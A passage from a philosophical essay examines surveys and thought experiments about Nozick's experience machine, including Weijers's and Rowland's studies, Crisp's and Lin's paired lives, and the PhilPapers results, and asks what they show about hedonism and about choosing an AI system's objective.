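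The share of people who stayed out fell from 58 to 32 percent when reality no longer included their existing relationships. Weijers concludes that losing those relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the percentages measure how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it. If most people had been nearly undecided, losing their friends might have changed their choice even though they still valued reality almost as much as before.

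The addition also changes several things at once. With everyone gone, life outside looks lonely and less pleasant, which gives even a hedonist a new reason to enter. Life outside is also no longer familiar, so refusing no longer preserves the status quo. The respondent learns that everyone she trusts has judged the machine worth entering. And she doesn't have to worry about abandoning her children, a worry people may find hard to set aside even when a survey tells them to.

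So relationships cannot account for all 26 points. But the 26 points make it hard to believe that most people who refuse Nozick's offer do so only to stay in contact with reality. Reality is still there when their friends have gone, so someone who cared about it above all would still refuse.

Weijers also compared people who accepted the first offer with people who refused it. Those who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed more often in the past week, were more likely to accept. Each extra point on the depression question was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of refusing. This fits the idea that people compare the pleasure on offer with the pleasure they already have, since a depressed person has more to gain. But Weijers tested many traits without correcting for how many he tried, which he called "fishing", so some of these links could easily be due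 to chance.

One of his results seems to conflict with the idea that people refuse in order to keep their friends. When he analysed several measures of flourishing together, people with more supportive and rewarding relationships were more likely to accept the first offer, even though it would cut them off from those relationships. They were also more likely to accept when their friends had gone. Perhaps they mostly wanted to keep experiencing such friendships and trusted the machine to provide that experience. The statistical evidence is thin in both cases, so this explanation is a guess that another study would need to test.

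In his 2019 slides, Weijers asks what the remaining 32 percent wanted. They might have valued reality itself, the chance to make new real friends, or the real places where they lived. He suggests two thought experiments to separate these motives. In the first, you must enter a machine and choose between a program with copies of the people you like and one with copies of the places you like. In the second, every other person is gone, and you can either stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that continues your old relationships. Both options are equally pleasant.

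Weijers expects people to choose simulated company in each case and concludes that Nozick was wrong about the supreme importance of reality, but he had not yet surveyed anyone on these questions. The second case is also hard to imagine as he intends, because few readers will believe that the last person on Earth could be as happy alone as among apparent friends. Readers who choose the machine to escape loneliness are choosing pleasure, so their choice doesn't show how they weigh real places against simulated people.

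### A machine for everyone

The surveys discussed so far were about one person's choice, while an AI system that maximized happiness might decide for everybody. Inglis came closer to that situation in *The universal pure pleasure machine* (2021), a survey at a Chinese university. In her scenario, every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like heroin's, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of respondents said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve".

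This is wireheading for the whole world, and the students rejected it more firmly than any group in the other surveys rejected the experience machine. Inglis takes the result as evidence against hedonism about well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, noting that describing everyone's fate may prompt moral judgments and that respondents may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting.

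The caution is justified, because a student could think that each connected person was very well off and still deny that humanity should aim at such a future, since art, science and the rest of civilization would end. Her answer would count against hedonistic utilitarianism as a goal, but it might not count against hedonism about well-being. It is still relevant evidence for designers choosing an AI system's objective, although it bears more on what the system should aim at than on premise 2.

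Inglis also surveyed a population that the earlier surveys did not include. But the results cannot show whether Chinese and American students would respond differently to Nozick's machine, because the questions were about a different machine and a different kind of value.

### The results together

The table gives the share of respondents who chose or recommended the machine or pill, or approved of its use. For the reversed questions, it gives the share who stayed inside.

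| Survey | What people were considering | In favour |
|---|---|---:|
| Weijers, 2012 students | Nozick's 1974 offer | 16% (13 of 79) |
| Weijers, 2012 students | A rewritten, permanent offer | About 34% |
| Weijers, 2012 students | The rewritten offer, for a stranger | 52% (43 of 82) |
| Weijers, 2012 students | A stranger who has spent half his life inside | 55% (42 of 77) |
| Weijers, 2011 students | An offer to a stranger | 48% (45 of 93) |
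| Weijers, 2011 students | A stranger who has spent half his life inside | 60% (75 of 124) |
| De Brigard, American students | Leaving the machine for a very different life | 59% |
| Smith, mixed sample from two countries | Leaving the machine and starting anew | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's offer | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | An experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, American adults | A permanent machine for one person | 42% (of 140) |
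| Weijers, American adults | The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 68% (of 101) |
| Inglis, students in China | Constant pleasure for every sentient being | 5.3% |

Support for a simulated life ranges from 16 to 71 percent, depending on the question and who answers it. Citing only one of these numbers can make the public look firmly for or against Nozick.

### How much of the refusal each explanation covers

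The 2012 students' answers give a rough breakdown of the original 84 percent who refused. Clearer wording reduced refusals by about 18 points, or roughly a fifth of the total. Asking about a stranger reduced them by another 18. Giving the stranger a history in the machine reduced them by 2 points, or about 8 if we combine the two years. That would be at most a tenth of the original refusals, and the surveys are too imprecise to rule out no effect at all. After all three changes, 45 percent of the students still thought Boris should choose reality.

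The measured effect of status quo bias alone is therefore modest. In 2018, Weijers tentatively put it at 25 percent. This is close to the sum of the last two steps on his slides, so he seems to attribute to status quo bias everything that changes when people choose for a stranger.

The effect of relationships looks larger. When friends and family had already gone, refusals among the American adults fell from 58 to 32 percent, a relative drop of 45 percent. We cannot add this to the other figures because it comes from different people and overlaps with the other explanations. Choosing for a stranger, for example, also removes the respondent's own friends from the decision, so much of the effect Weijers found by introducing Boris may have come from relationships.

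These figures weaken one premise of the argument from refusals. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) state it, the argument requires that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when they ignore their duties to others. Weijers and Unger suggest that a vast majority might mean at least 70 percent of all answers, or 80 percent once researchers remove the confused ones. The 84 percent refusal rate for Nozick's offer is well above 70 percent, but the rates of 66 percent for the rewritten offer and 58 percent among American adults are below it.

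The figures are also a problem for hedonism. If only pleasure mattered and people reliably recognized what was best, nearly everyone should have sent Boris into the machine, where he had already had almost all of his best experiences, but about 45 percent would not. A hedonist has to say that these respondents misjudged his well-being, and the survey gives no independent reason to think the other 55 percent judged it correctly.

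None of these surveys isolates the value people place on reality itself. When a survey offers a real life as an option, that life also includes real company, real places and the chance to affect others, and a person might want any of these without caring about reality as such. Varying the amount of extra pleasure in small steps would show how much of it people would give up to stay outside the machine, but none of the surveys does this.

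Weijers and Nicholls propose a cleaner question about two people whose lives were very different from the respondent's. One spent his whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, never found out, and had very positive experiences. The other lived in reality and had slightly positive ones. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 how good each life was for the person who lived it. Nobody has to plug in or leave, so fear of the procedure and attachment to one's own life should matter much less, and the ratings would show how much better people think one life was than the other. But only the man in reality would have had real friends.

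## Comparing two lives that feel exactly the same

People deciding whether to enter or leave the machine weigh reality against extra pleasure, and often against the life they already have. Some philosophers avoid both complications by comparing two complete lives that feel the same, one lived in reality and one in the machine. Nobody has to choose between entering and leaving, and the reader only judges whether one life was better for the person who lived it.

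### Crisp's pair of lives

*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003 workshop paper, published in a journal in 2006) describes two women, P and Q. P writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries. She is courageous, kind, witty and loving, makes her major decisions for herself, and enjoys all of this. Q spends her whole life in an experience machine. Neuropsychologists have copied P's experiences and replay them to Q, so introspection would reveal no difference between the two lives.

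Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off. Crisp wrote the paper to defend hedonism, but he concedes that this is "surely a claim from which most of us will recoil".

A hedonist cannot escape by measuring pleasure differently. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as the view that any two beings with identical pleasures and pains must also be identical in how well and poorly off they were. If h stands for all the pleasures and pains in a life, and f for whatever rule turns them into well-being, then

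W(P) = f(h) = W(Q)

The rule might add up intensity and duration, or rank the pleasure of reading Shakespeare above bodily pleasures, as Mill did. Either way, h is the same for both women, so the result is the same. If P is even slightly better off than Q, hedonism is false.

Nozick's original case requires a stronger judgment than Crisp's, in which both lives are equally pleasant. Someone who rejects Nozick's machine must judge that contact with reality is worth more than the machine's extra pleasure.

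### Lin's argument

Lin's version concerns two people, A and B, whose lives are experientially identical except that B's takes place in a machine. Nobody depends on B or cares about him. Weijers and Nicholls set out the argument as follows:

1. A has more well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more well-being than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Lin says that status quo bias cannot affect this comparison because neither life changes. A stays in reality and B stays in the machine, so the reader has no home or family to lose by giving either answer. Fear of malfunction cannot affect it either, because B's machine must have worked for his entire life for his experiences to match A's.

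The argument also doesn't depend on what people desire or whether they would plug in. It therefore avoids Baber's complaint that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory, and the objection from Barber and Feldman that people might refuse the machine only because they already think hedonism is false.

Readers presumably live as A does, so they may still favor the kind of life they know. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer, 2017) claims only that Crisp's version "better avoids" status quo bias than Nozick's. But a vague sympathy for A's way of life should influence readers less than the prospect of losing their own.

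Hedonists may complain that the first premise assumes what Lin is trying to prove. Lin answers that in every valid argument, the premises can't all be true unless the conclusion is, so this alone doesn't mean an argument begs the question. The test is whether someone could have a reason to accept the first premise before rejecting hedonism, and Crisp's own reaction suggests that someone could.

### Kagan's deceived businessman

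The comparison can be made without an experience machine. Crisp's blog post *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* dismisses the machine as a distraction. In it, he tells a reader that one could simply compare two people with the same net pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan devised a well-known pair of such lives. Two successful businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving businesses and the respect of their communities. The first man was right. The second man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the company would soon go bankrupt. He never found out, so his life felt exactly like the first man's.

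This resembles Nozick's example of the father whose family only pretends to love him, but it adds a second businessman for comparison. Neither businessman has electrodes on his brain, so discomfort with technology cannot explain why the deceived man's life seems worse.

In *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, Weijers (2017) doubts that people can judge the case as Kagan intended. So much deception would be hard to miss, and the unfaithful wife's hugs might be less tender. Someone who imagines colder hugs is comparing a more pleasant life with a less pleasant one, a form of imaginative resistance. Readers also know about the affair, though the husband does not, and most affairs they have heard of came to light and ended badly.

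Weijers offers a more believable case in which the deception is kind. Jenny and Fred are married atheists, and Jenny loves talking with Fred about the arguments against religion. Fred secretly becomes religious. His new faith celebrates marriage, so he puts more effort into their relationship, and he keeps up the conversations because they make her happy. They die together in a balloon accident before she finds out. Weijers asks whether this Jenny had a better life than a second Jenny, who was less happy and had a weaker marriage, but whose husband never converted or deceived her.

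Many readers will probably favour the first Jenny, but that would do little to support hedonism. Her marriage really is better, and anyone who thinks relationships matter in themselves will count that in her favour along with her happiness. Even if pleasure alone explained the preference, it would show only that her added pleasure outweighs being deceived about one subject. The deception could still have made her life somewhat worse.

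### Rowland's survey

Rowland gave 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk a version of Weijers's story about Boris, modified to make the two lives equally pleasant. Boris has again divided his life between reality and the machine, but this time half of his most enjoyable experiences happened in each. Rowland told participants repeatedly that Boris would be equally happy whichever life he chose.

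Rowland also removed the option of keeping one's current life. Both lives will be new to Boris, and he will die if he chooses neither. As in Weijers's survey, respondents said what would be best for Boris himself and briefly explained their answers.

Seventy-three of the 81, or 90 percent, said that Boris should choose the real life. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from the low eighties to the mid-nineties. Of the eight who chose the machine, only one clearly understood the case and preferred the machine. The other seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

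Boris's two lives are equally happy but may contain different experiences. A person could therefore believe that some experiences in the real life would be better for Boris without being more pleasant, so Rowland's result bears more directly on hedonism than on other mental state theories. Crisp's and Lin's pairs rule out this possibility because the two lives in each pair feel exactly the same.

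Respondents had only two boxes to choose from, so a convinced hedonist could not say that the lives were equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake severely undermines the study.

Rowland replies that indifferent people would have ticked each box about equally often. If all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, we would expect about eight more among those who chose reality. Removing all 16 leaves 65 people, or 80 percent of the whole sample, who preferred the real life. If only the one machine answer that Rowland could not otherwise explain came from an indifferent person, we would expect about two indifferent people in total.

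This estimate fails if indifferent people do not choose at random. Someone who thinks the lives are probably equal might still tick "real life" in case reality matters. The written explanations are better evidence. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, and most described reality as mattering in itself. But people who have just had to choose an answer may look for a reason to support it. A third box for "no difference" would have been an easy improvement, though the result still has some value without it.

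### When reality costs nothing

Weijers thinks all of these comparisons share a deeper fault, which he calls the freebie problem. The real life has everything the machine life has, plus contact with reality, so a person can choose it without giving anything up. Unless she is completely certain that only experiences matter, she should choose the real life just to be safe. Her choice is therefore very weak evidence of how much she values reality.

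Suppose that both lives contain 7 points of pleasure, and that contact with reality adds 2 points if it matters and nothing if it doesn't. A woman who is 95 percent sure of hedonism gives a 5 percent chance to reality being worth those 2 points. For her, the expected value of the real life is

7 + (0.05 × 2) = 7.1

and the machine life is worth 7. She should therefore choose reality, even though she is nearly certain that the two lives are equally good.

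| How likely she thinks it is that reality matters | Real life | Machine life | Choice | Extra pleasure needed to prefer the machine |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0% | 7 | 7 | Either | Any amount |
| 5% | 7.1 | 7 | Reality | More than 0.1 |
| 100% | 9 | 7 | Reality | More than 2 |

In Rowland's survey, the women in the last two rows would choose the same answer, even though one is almost a hedonist and the other is certain that hedonism is false.

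The problem is most serious when people have to choose. Rowland asked what it would be best for Boris to do, and a cautious hedonist can recommend the real life without believing that it is better. Lin's first premise is instead about how well off A and B are, and the same hedonist should say that they are probably equal, just as someone who accepts free fire insurance can still believe that her house won't burn down. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more are effectively equivalent in most cases. That may be true of people filling in a survey quickly, but not of everyone who thinks about Lin's question.

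Caution also doesn't explain the strength of the reaction very well. The woman who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should rate the real life only a tenth of a point higher, which is hardly a reason to strongly resist calling the two lives equal. Researchers could ask people to rate each life separately. If many gave the real life a 9 and the other a 7, the gap would be difficult to explain as caution, while ratings of 7 for both would support Weijers.

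*The freebie problem* (2018) extends the criticism to every thought experiment with this structure that aims to discover what we value. Extended that far, the criticism dismisses evidence we normally accept. Weijers himself imagines two lives equally rich in truth, beauty and friendship, one very happy and the other very sad. He says that even someone who thinks only truth, beauty and friendship matter should choose the happy life, in case happiness matters too. He is right about which life to choose. But most of us also judge that the happy person was better off, and we usually treat that judgment as some evidence that happiness matters, because holding everything else fixed is an ordinary way to find out whether something makes a difference.

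Weijers and Nicholls would return to comparisons in which people must give up some pleasure for reality. In the example, even a small sacrifice would reveal the difference between the two women. If the machine life had 7.5 points of pleasure, the near-hedonist would switch to it, while the woman who was certain that reality mattered would stay with the real one. The right amount of extra pleasure depends on how much doubt about hedonism is reasonable, which Weijers and Nicholls leave open.

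### Whether we are judging the lives' effects on others

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, explain the judgment differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in 2014 that morality biases our comparison of the lives. P's novel and discoveries benefit other people, while Q does nothing for anyone. They think we correctly judge that P's life is morally better, but mistake this for a judgment that it is better for her.

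This mistake is plausible because Crisp also makes P kind and courageous, and an admirable life is easy to confuse with a fortunate one. Lin's stipulation that nobody cares about or depends on B only partly helps, because it ensures that B neglects nobody, but A may still do more good.

We can test the explanation by making the two women's effects on the world equal. Suppose someone connects Q's tank to Nozick's result machine, which produces the same novel and discoveries, so that readers and patients benefit exactly as they do in P's case. De Lazari-Radek and Singer should then expect the difference between the lives to disappear. For many people it probably shrinks, but P still has friends who know her, and Q has never met anyone.

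Kagan's case is harder for hedonists to explain. Both businessmen run companies and provide for their families, and the deceived man may do even more for other people, since so many of them are exploiting him. His life still seems worse for him. Weijers notes that the others wrong him morally, so a hedonist could say that we are reacting to this mistreatment. But that differs from the explanation about contributing to the world, and it doesn't apply to a version of Q's life in which nobody wrongs her.

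Rowland's survey also counts against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Rowland told respondents to ignore society and everyone close to Boris. People don't always follow such instructions, but most of those who chose reality said it matters in itself. Rowland does not report that they gave the good Boris might do for others as a reason.

Crisp suggests two further replies for the hedonist. If everything we do has been determined in advance, it is unclear why P is any more autonomous than Q. And people who think that only outcomes matter morally, regardless of who brings them about, should be wary of giving P special credit for writing the novel herself. These replies may reduce the value of autonomy and achievement, but they don't address Q's lack of a friend.

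### Some weight, but how much?

If Lin's argument succeeds, contact with reality, or at least something that comes with it, such as having real friends, contributes to well-being. The argument does not show how much pleasure that contribution is worth, because when two lives are equally pleasant, the real one is better whether contact with reality is worth 0.1 points or 5.

Lin's conclusion is therefore compatible with the view Rowland sees in De Brigard's results, that reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more. Someone who holds this view would choose reality for Boris when the two lives are equally happy, and the machine when it offers far more happiness.

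Ninety percent of Rowland's respondents recommended reality when pleasure was equal, while 45 percent of Weijers's 2012 students did when the machine was much more pleasant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 45 percent of people would prefer reality when pleasure was equal but would not give up the extra pleasure in Weijers's scenario for it. This estimate is very rough, because Rowland's respondents were American online workers, Weijers's were New Zealand students, and the wording differed in several ways. But it shows how a large majority could reject hedonism and still be divided about the machine.

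The comparison also leaves open whether contact with reality has any value without pleasure. Crisp imagines a third woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and lives by her own choices, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Someone could agree with him about R and still think P is better off than Q if they believe that contact with reality makes pleasure more valuable but has no value alone.

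For example, contact with reality might add 2 points to any life, or it might raise the value of a life's pleasure by 30 percent. If P has 7 points of pleasure, her life is worth 9 on the first view and 9.1 on the second, which is almost the same. But if someone has only 1 point of pleasure, her real life is worth 3 on the first view and 1.3 on the second. If a machine offered her 2 points, she would be better off staying out on the first view and entering on the second.

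Severe suffering makes the weighting even harder. Pummer thinks it plausible that if a life contains no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, no quantity of friendship or knowledge could raise its well-being above some limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points and does not apply to a life with slightly less pain. Then two lives could have the same enormous amount of friendship and knowledge and differ only by a tiny drop of pain, yet one would stay at 10 points or below while the other could rise to a million. Pummer finds it very hard to believe that a drop of pain could make such a large difference, and treats this as a challenge to anyone who counts goods other than pleasure toward well-being.

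One way to avoid the jump is to cap how much these other goods can add to any life, however much pain that life contains. But if the value of contact with reality is capped, a machine that provides enough pleasure will always be better.

An AI system deciding between the two lives would need these answers. In the earlier example of a person with 6 points of pleasure outside and 9 in the machine, the system would have to know whether contact with reality is worth the 3-point difference, and Lin's argument shows only that it is worth more than zero. A commenter on Crisp's post similarly asks what knowledge could be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine, and says that if none could, the value of knowledge makes no practical difference. An AI that used reality only to break ties would put almost everyone in the machine, because the machine would nearly always offer at least a little more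 pleasure.

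## Whether the refusal would survive reflection

Most people seem to value contact with reality, at least when it doesn't reduce their pleasure. A hedonist can accept this and still predict that people would change their minds if they thought harder or knew why they had reacted as they did. If she is right, the refusal is poor support for premise 2.

A judgement could survive reflection in at least three senses:

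1. It stays the same when irrelevant details of the wording change.
2. People still hold it after they learn what caused it.
3. People trained to think about such cases share it.

A judgement can pass these tests and still be false, and a feeling can outlast a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. People might likewise feel reluctant to enter the machine even if they stopped believing that life inside is worse, so the test should be whether they would keep that belief after reflection.

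Weijers's 2012 surveys showed that refusals of Nozick's offer are not very stable, but some of the wording changes in those surveys were relevant to the choice. If the new wording makes the machine sound more pleasant, someone who weighs pleasure against reality ought to answer differently.

Researchers have varied the wording much less when testing the judgement that a real life is better than a machine life that feels the same. Philosophers also disagree about how compelling this judgement is. Crisp expected most of us to recoil from calling the two lives equal. Bramble finds their equality much more intuitive than the claim that someone halfway through her life would do best to plug in. If many readers are like him, they may dislike plugging in partly because it breaks off a life already under way.

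### How the wish for reality might have formed

Silverstein explains the refusal in a way that would discredit it without attributing it to fear or carelessness. He argues that most of us have learned to want contact with the real world because wanting it tends to make people happier. A woman who wants to know whether her brakes work and who her friends really are avoids a good deal of misery. Desires that tend to lead to happiness grow stronger, and those that lead away from it, including the desire for happiness itself, grow weaker. Our judgements about well-being then follow our desires, so we come to feel that reality matters more than happiness, and we would feel this even if happiness were the only thing good for us.

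The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that the refusals themselves seem to be counterexamples to it. This objection is good if Silverstein means that people refuse in order to get pleasure, but weaker if his claim is about how their desires first formed. For example, a man may have started going to church for the singing and now go because he believes in God, even if he no longer enjoys the singing.

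A better reason for doubt is that wanting and liking are partly separate in the brain, which the LessWrong forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* also discusses. The salt-starved rats illustrate that something other than pleasure can strengthen a desire.

Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation that would discredit the refusal in much the same way. Early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive. Those who felt that accomplishment mattered in itself made better hunters, and their groups rewarded them with food and status. We may have inherited these attitudes because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not authenticity and accomplishment are good for the people who have them.

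Bramble asks how either process would produce the judgement that contact with reality is good for people in general, including strangers who may not want it. Wanting real friends might lead a person to look for some, but he thinks neither Silverstein nor Crisp has explained the step to this general judgement. He also offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for someone, yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. But one philosopher's report about his own desires is weak evidence, and Silverstein could answer that Bramble picked up the judgement from people who do have the desire.

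If a reader accepts Silverstein's whole story, whether she should give up her judgement depends on whether the same causes would have produced it even if it were false. If a woman learns that her conviction that her neighbour is a thief came from a dream, she should drop it, because she could have had the same dream about an honest man. She should keep it if it came from seeing him climb out of someone's window with a television. Silverstein's causes are like the dream, because they would have produced the same judgement in a world where only pleasure mattered.

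Silverstein's explanation would therefore remove most of the refusal's weight if it were correct. But he and Crisp describe how the judgement could have arisen without giving evidence that it did arise that way. None of the surveys described earlier tested whether people abandon the judgement when they hear such an account. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about the machine before and after they read Silverstein's argument.

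### Causes that introspection does not reveal

Readers may also be unable to tell why they refuse. Sharon Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, points out that our intuitions do not always respond to stipulations. Someone who agrees to assume that the machine never fails may still worry about failure without noticing. Hewitt thinks a thought experiment has to include concrete details that make such worries irrelevant, and that our feelings about the machine may then become less negative. For example, it might describe a town where the machines have run for two centuries without a fault and people use them as casually as they take a train.

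Weijers's rewritten offer, which added details of this kind, partly bears her out. Acceptance roughly doubled, but about two thirds still refused.

The moments of distress between deciding and entering raise the same problem, because Nozick simply asked readers to ignore them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares readers put off by this distress to people who avoid the dentist even though treatment would benefit them. A reader might refuse the machine just to avoid brief distress, which is a hedonistic motive, and sincerely say she cares about reality. Introspection might not correct her, since Weijers describes intuitive thinking as unconscious until the end, when it produces a gut feeling.

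But this is true of every intuitive judgement, including many good ones. An experienced nurse may correctly judge that a patient is ill without being able to explain the judgement. To discredit the refusal, a hedonist has to show that some hidden cause distorts it. Researchers looked for such causes in the surveys by changing the scenario and seeing whose answers changed. They found several distortions, but many people still chose reality after the researchers had tried to remove them.

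Hewitt also makes an argument that is harder to answer. In the actual world, people may get the most pleasure by valuing other things for their own sake. A man who visits a friend in hospital only for his own enjoyment will probably not enjoy it, and may not keep the friend. Hedonism could therefore justify him in treating friendship as valuable in itself. But that attitude, though useful in ordinary life, might mislead him about a machine that supplies the pleasure whatever his attitude is.

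Hewitt argues that people would have anti-hedonistic intuitions even if hedonism were true, so the intuitions are not straightforward evidence against it. The argument does not assume that anyone misread the scenario, and it does not rely on a theory of unconscious motives. Its weakness is that it explains why it would be useful to value friendship and knowledge for their own sake, but the belief that they are valuable in this way could be both useful and true.

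### Whether the person would survive

If entering the machine meant dying, refusing it would not be evidence that reality has value. Entering might mean dying because erasing a person's memory of choosing the machine might end her life. Bramble rejects this possibility, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to him. In his example, somebody else plugs in a sleeping person, who has no such memory to erase.

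The philosopher Christopher Belshaw's version of the worry is harder to answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2014 that the machine would have to change far more than one memory. An ordinary person who suddenly seemed to "rival Proust as a novelist" would find the experience odd, because she knows she is nothing special. To convince her, the machine would have to alter her beliefs about herself, and perhaps much of her character. It would have to do this to the sleeper as much as to someone who chose to enter, and after enough changes, the person enjoying the success might not be the one who fell asleep.

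The encyclopedia treats the person's survival as part of the scenario and counts doubts about it as imaginative resistance. That is a fair reading of Nozick, but Hewitt's point about stipulations applies to it, since readers might still feel that the person dies despite the stipulation.

Changing the case is better. The machine could bring success slowly, with years of bad drafts and rejection letters, and its user would have no more reason to be surprised than a real novelist. Or she could be in the machine from birth, like Crisp's Q, so the machine would have no earlier person to destroy. Anyone who still thinks Q is worse off than P must have a different reason.

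### Duties that intrude on the question

Moral concerns probably influence more people than doubts about survival do. Nozick's stipulation that everyone else could plug in too does not always remove these concerns. In Löhr's (2019) study of philosophers' judgements about the machine, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, one philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that a girlfriend would be sad.

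The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such respondents to jurors who must set aside their moral judgement of a defendant but may be unable to. It adds that common-sense morality condemns plugging in as self-indulgent, and that the machine looks more appealing once we carefully leave morality out.

A reader can test whether duty to others explains her reluctance by imagining a contented hermit whom nobody depends on or would miss, and asking whether the machine would be best for him. If her reluctance vanishes, duty to others was probably behind it. The hermit also has no friends to lose, so any remaining reluctance must concern something else, such as what he knows or does. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that when we compare equally pleasant lives, we mistake a morally better life for one that is better for the person living it. If they are right, no reluctance should remain in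 the hermit's case.

Other judgements could also influence the refusal. Bramble mentions the thought that a life in the machine is meaningless, aesthetically poor or low in achievement. Someone could believe all of this and still hold that the life is good for the person living it. But on many theories that reject hedonism, achievement is one of the things that make a life go well, so a critic cannot dismiss a lack of achievement as irrelevant without assuming that those theories are wrong.

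### Weighing gains and losses

In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) doubts that people's answers are intuitions about what is valuable. He thinks people are working out what they would gain and lose, which could explain why their answers vary so much. He also distinguishes how well a person is doing from how well her life is going. A woman in the machine might be doing well, because she enjoys every day, while her life goes badly because her marriage and career do not exist. Two people could agree on both judgments and still give opposite answers because they weigh them differently.

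This is a reason not to infer a theory of well-being directly from a percentage. It doesn't help hedonists much, because anyone who weighs reality itself against pleasure already gives reality some weight. But some people may be weighing only pleasures and pains, such as years of bliss against the misery of saying goodbye, and their calculations would be hedonistic whichever way they chose.

Stevenson's more practical complaint is that De Brigard's and Weijers's survey forms required participants to choose either the machine or reality. The forms had no box for "do not know", and none for how difficult participants found the choice or how certain they were. One of Stevenson's reviewers pointed out that participants could have added a third option or written about their indecision, but most people filling in a form choose from the boxes they are given. Stevenson had not yet tested his explanation.

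Still, we can estimate how many students might have been undecided by assuming, as Rowland did for indifferent people, that undecided people tick each box equally often. If all 13 of Weijers's students who accepted Nozick's offer were undecided, so were about 13 of the 66 who refused. That leaves 53, or 67 percent of the sample, who actually preferred reality. The result is much less secure in the scenario about Boris, who had already spent half his life in the machine. In that case, 42 students recommended the machine and 35 recommended reality, so as many as 70 of the 77 could have been undecided.

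Undecided people may not split evenly. Someone who cannot decide whether to leave everything she knows will probably stay where she is, so indecision could explain more of the refusals of Nozick's offer than this estimate allows. It would be less likely to skew the answers about Boris, who has no familiar life to fall back on.

### What trained philosophers think

The largest set of trained judgements comes from Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views, including whether they would enter the experience machine. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives percentages for the 1,642 who answered that question, leaving out the 143 who skipped it or were not familiar enough with it. The numbers in the last column are calculated from these percentages.

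| Would you enter? (accept or lean towards) | Share | Philosophers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 13.34% | 219 |
| No | 76.86% | 1,262 |
| Other | 9.81% | 161 |

Among philosophers who chose yes or no, 85 percent would stay out of the machine, almost the same as the 84 percent of Weijers's first-year students who refused Nozick's offer. About one philosopher in ten gave some other answer, which suggests that Stevenson is right to want a third option, although "other" covers more than indecision.

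The question was about what philosophers would do, so the figures do not show how many think life in the machine would be worse for them. Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers* had listed the question as "is it rational to enter?", but the survey used "would you enter?" and left the details of the machine to the respondent. Bourget and Chalmers later wrote in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked about rationality, but that Nozick had originally asked whether you would enter. Asking about rationality would not have isolated well-being either, since a parent might think it irrational to enter because of her children.

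Some philosophers would give these answers more weight than the students' because they come from experts. This is the expertise defence, which holds that only trained judgements about thought experiments count, so surveys of laypeople are irrelevant. In the student essay *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, Geist (2024) borrows Horvath and Koch's distinction between two ways of defending this view. Philosophers might understand better what is valuable, or they might be better at resisting distractions.

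If philosophers had a better grasp, we might expect their answers to differ from other people's, as a physicist's answers about falling objects do. Geist reports that philosophers' verdicts on thought experiments are much closer to laypeople's than experts' judgements are in other fields. The figures of 85 and 84 percent fit this pattern. Philosophers and students may both judge well, but then the philosophers' training adds nothing.

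Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than laypeople at resisting distractions by giving both groups several versions of the experience machine. A significant minority of the philosophers gave inconsistent answers, and as a group they were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople.

Löhr also examined the reasons people gave for choosing reality. Among those who chose it, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople showed imaginative failures of the kinds Weijers had found. His method of sorting reasons is crude, as he more or less grants, so the 7-point gap does not show that philosophers are worse at avoiding these failures, but it gives no support to the idea that they are better.

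Someone can answer two versions of the scenario differently without being confused. A woman might refuse the machine because she loves her work, but recommend it to a stranger because she assumes he does not love his. Löhr replies that the scenario describes the stranger as a typical person who is not suffering, so she would be adding to the story. She could still reasonably think her own life is more enjoyable than a typical one.

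The philosophers' refusals still have some value, because a clear majority can remain even when nearly half the reasons for its answer are bad. Suppose that 46 percent of the refusals in the PhilPapers survey also came from imaginative failures, and that we discard all of these while keeping every acceptance. About 681 refusals and 219 acceptances remain, so 76 percent would still stay out. This is only an illustration, since Löhr studied different philosophers.

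Philosophers may also be biased. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order of well-known ethical cases influenced moral philosophers as much as it did other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the textbook consensus against hedonism may also shape philosophers' reactions to the machine, in which case many refusals could stem in large part from a few textbooks.

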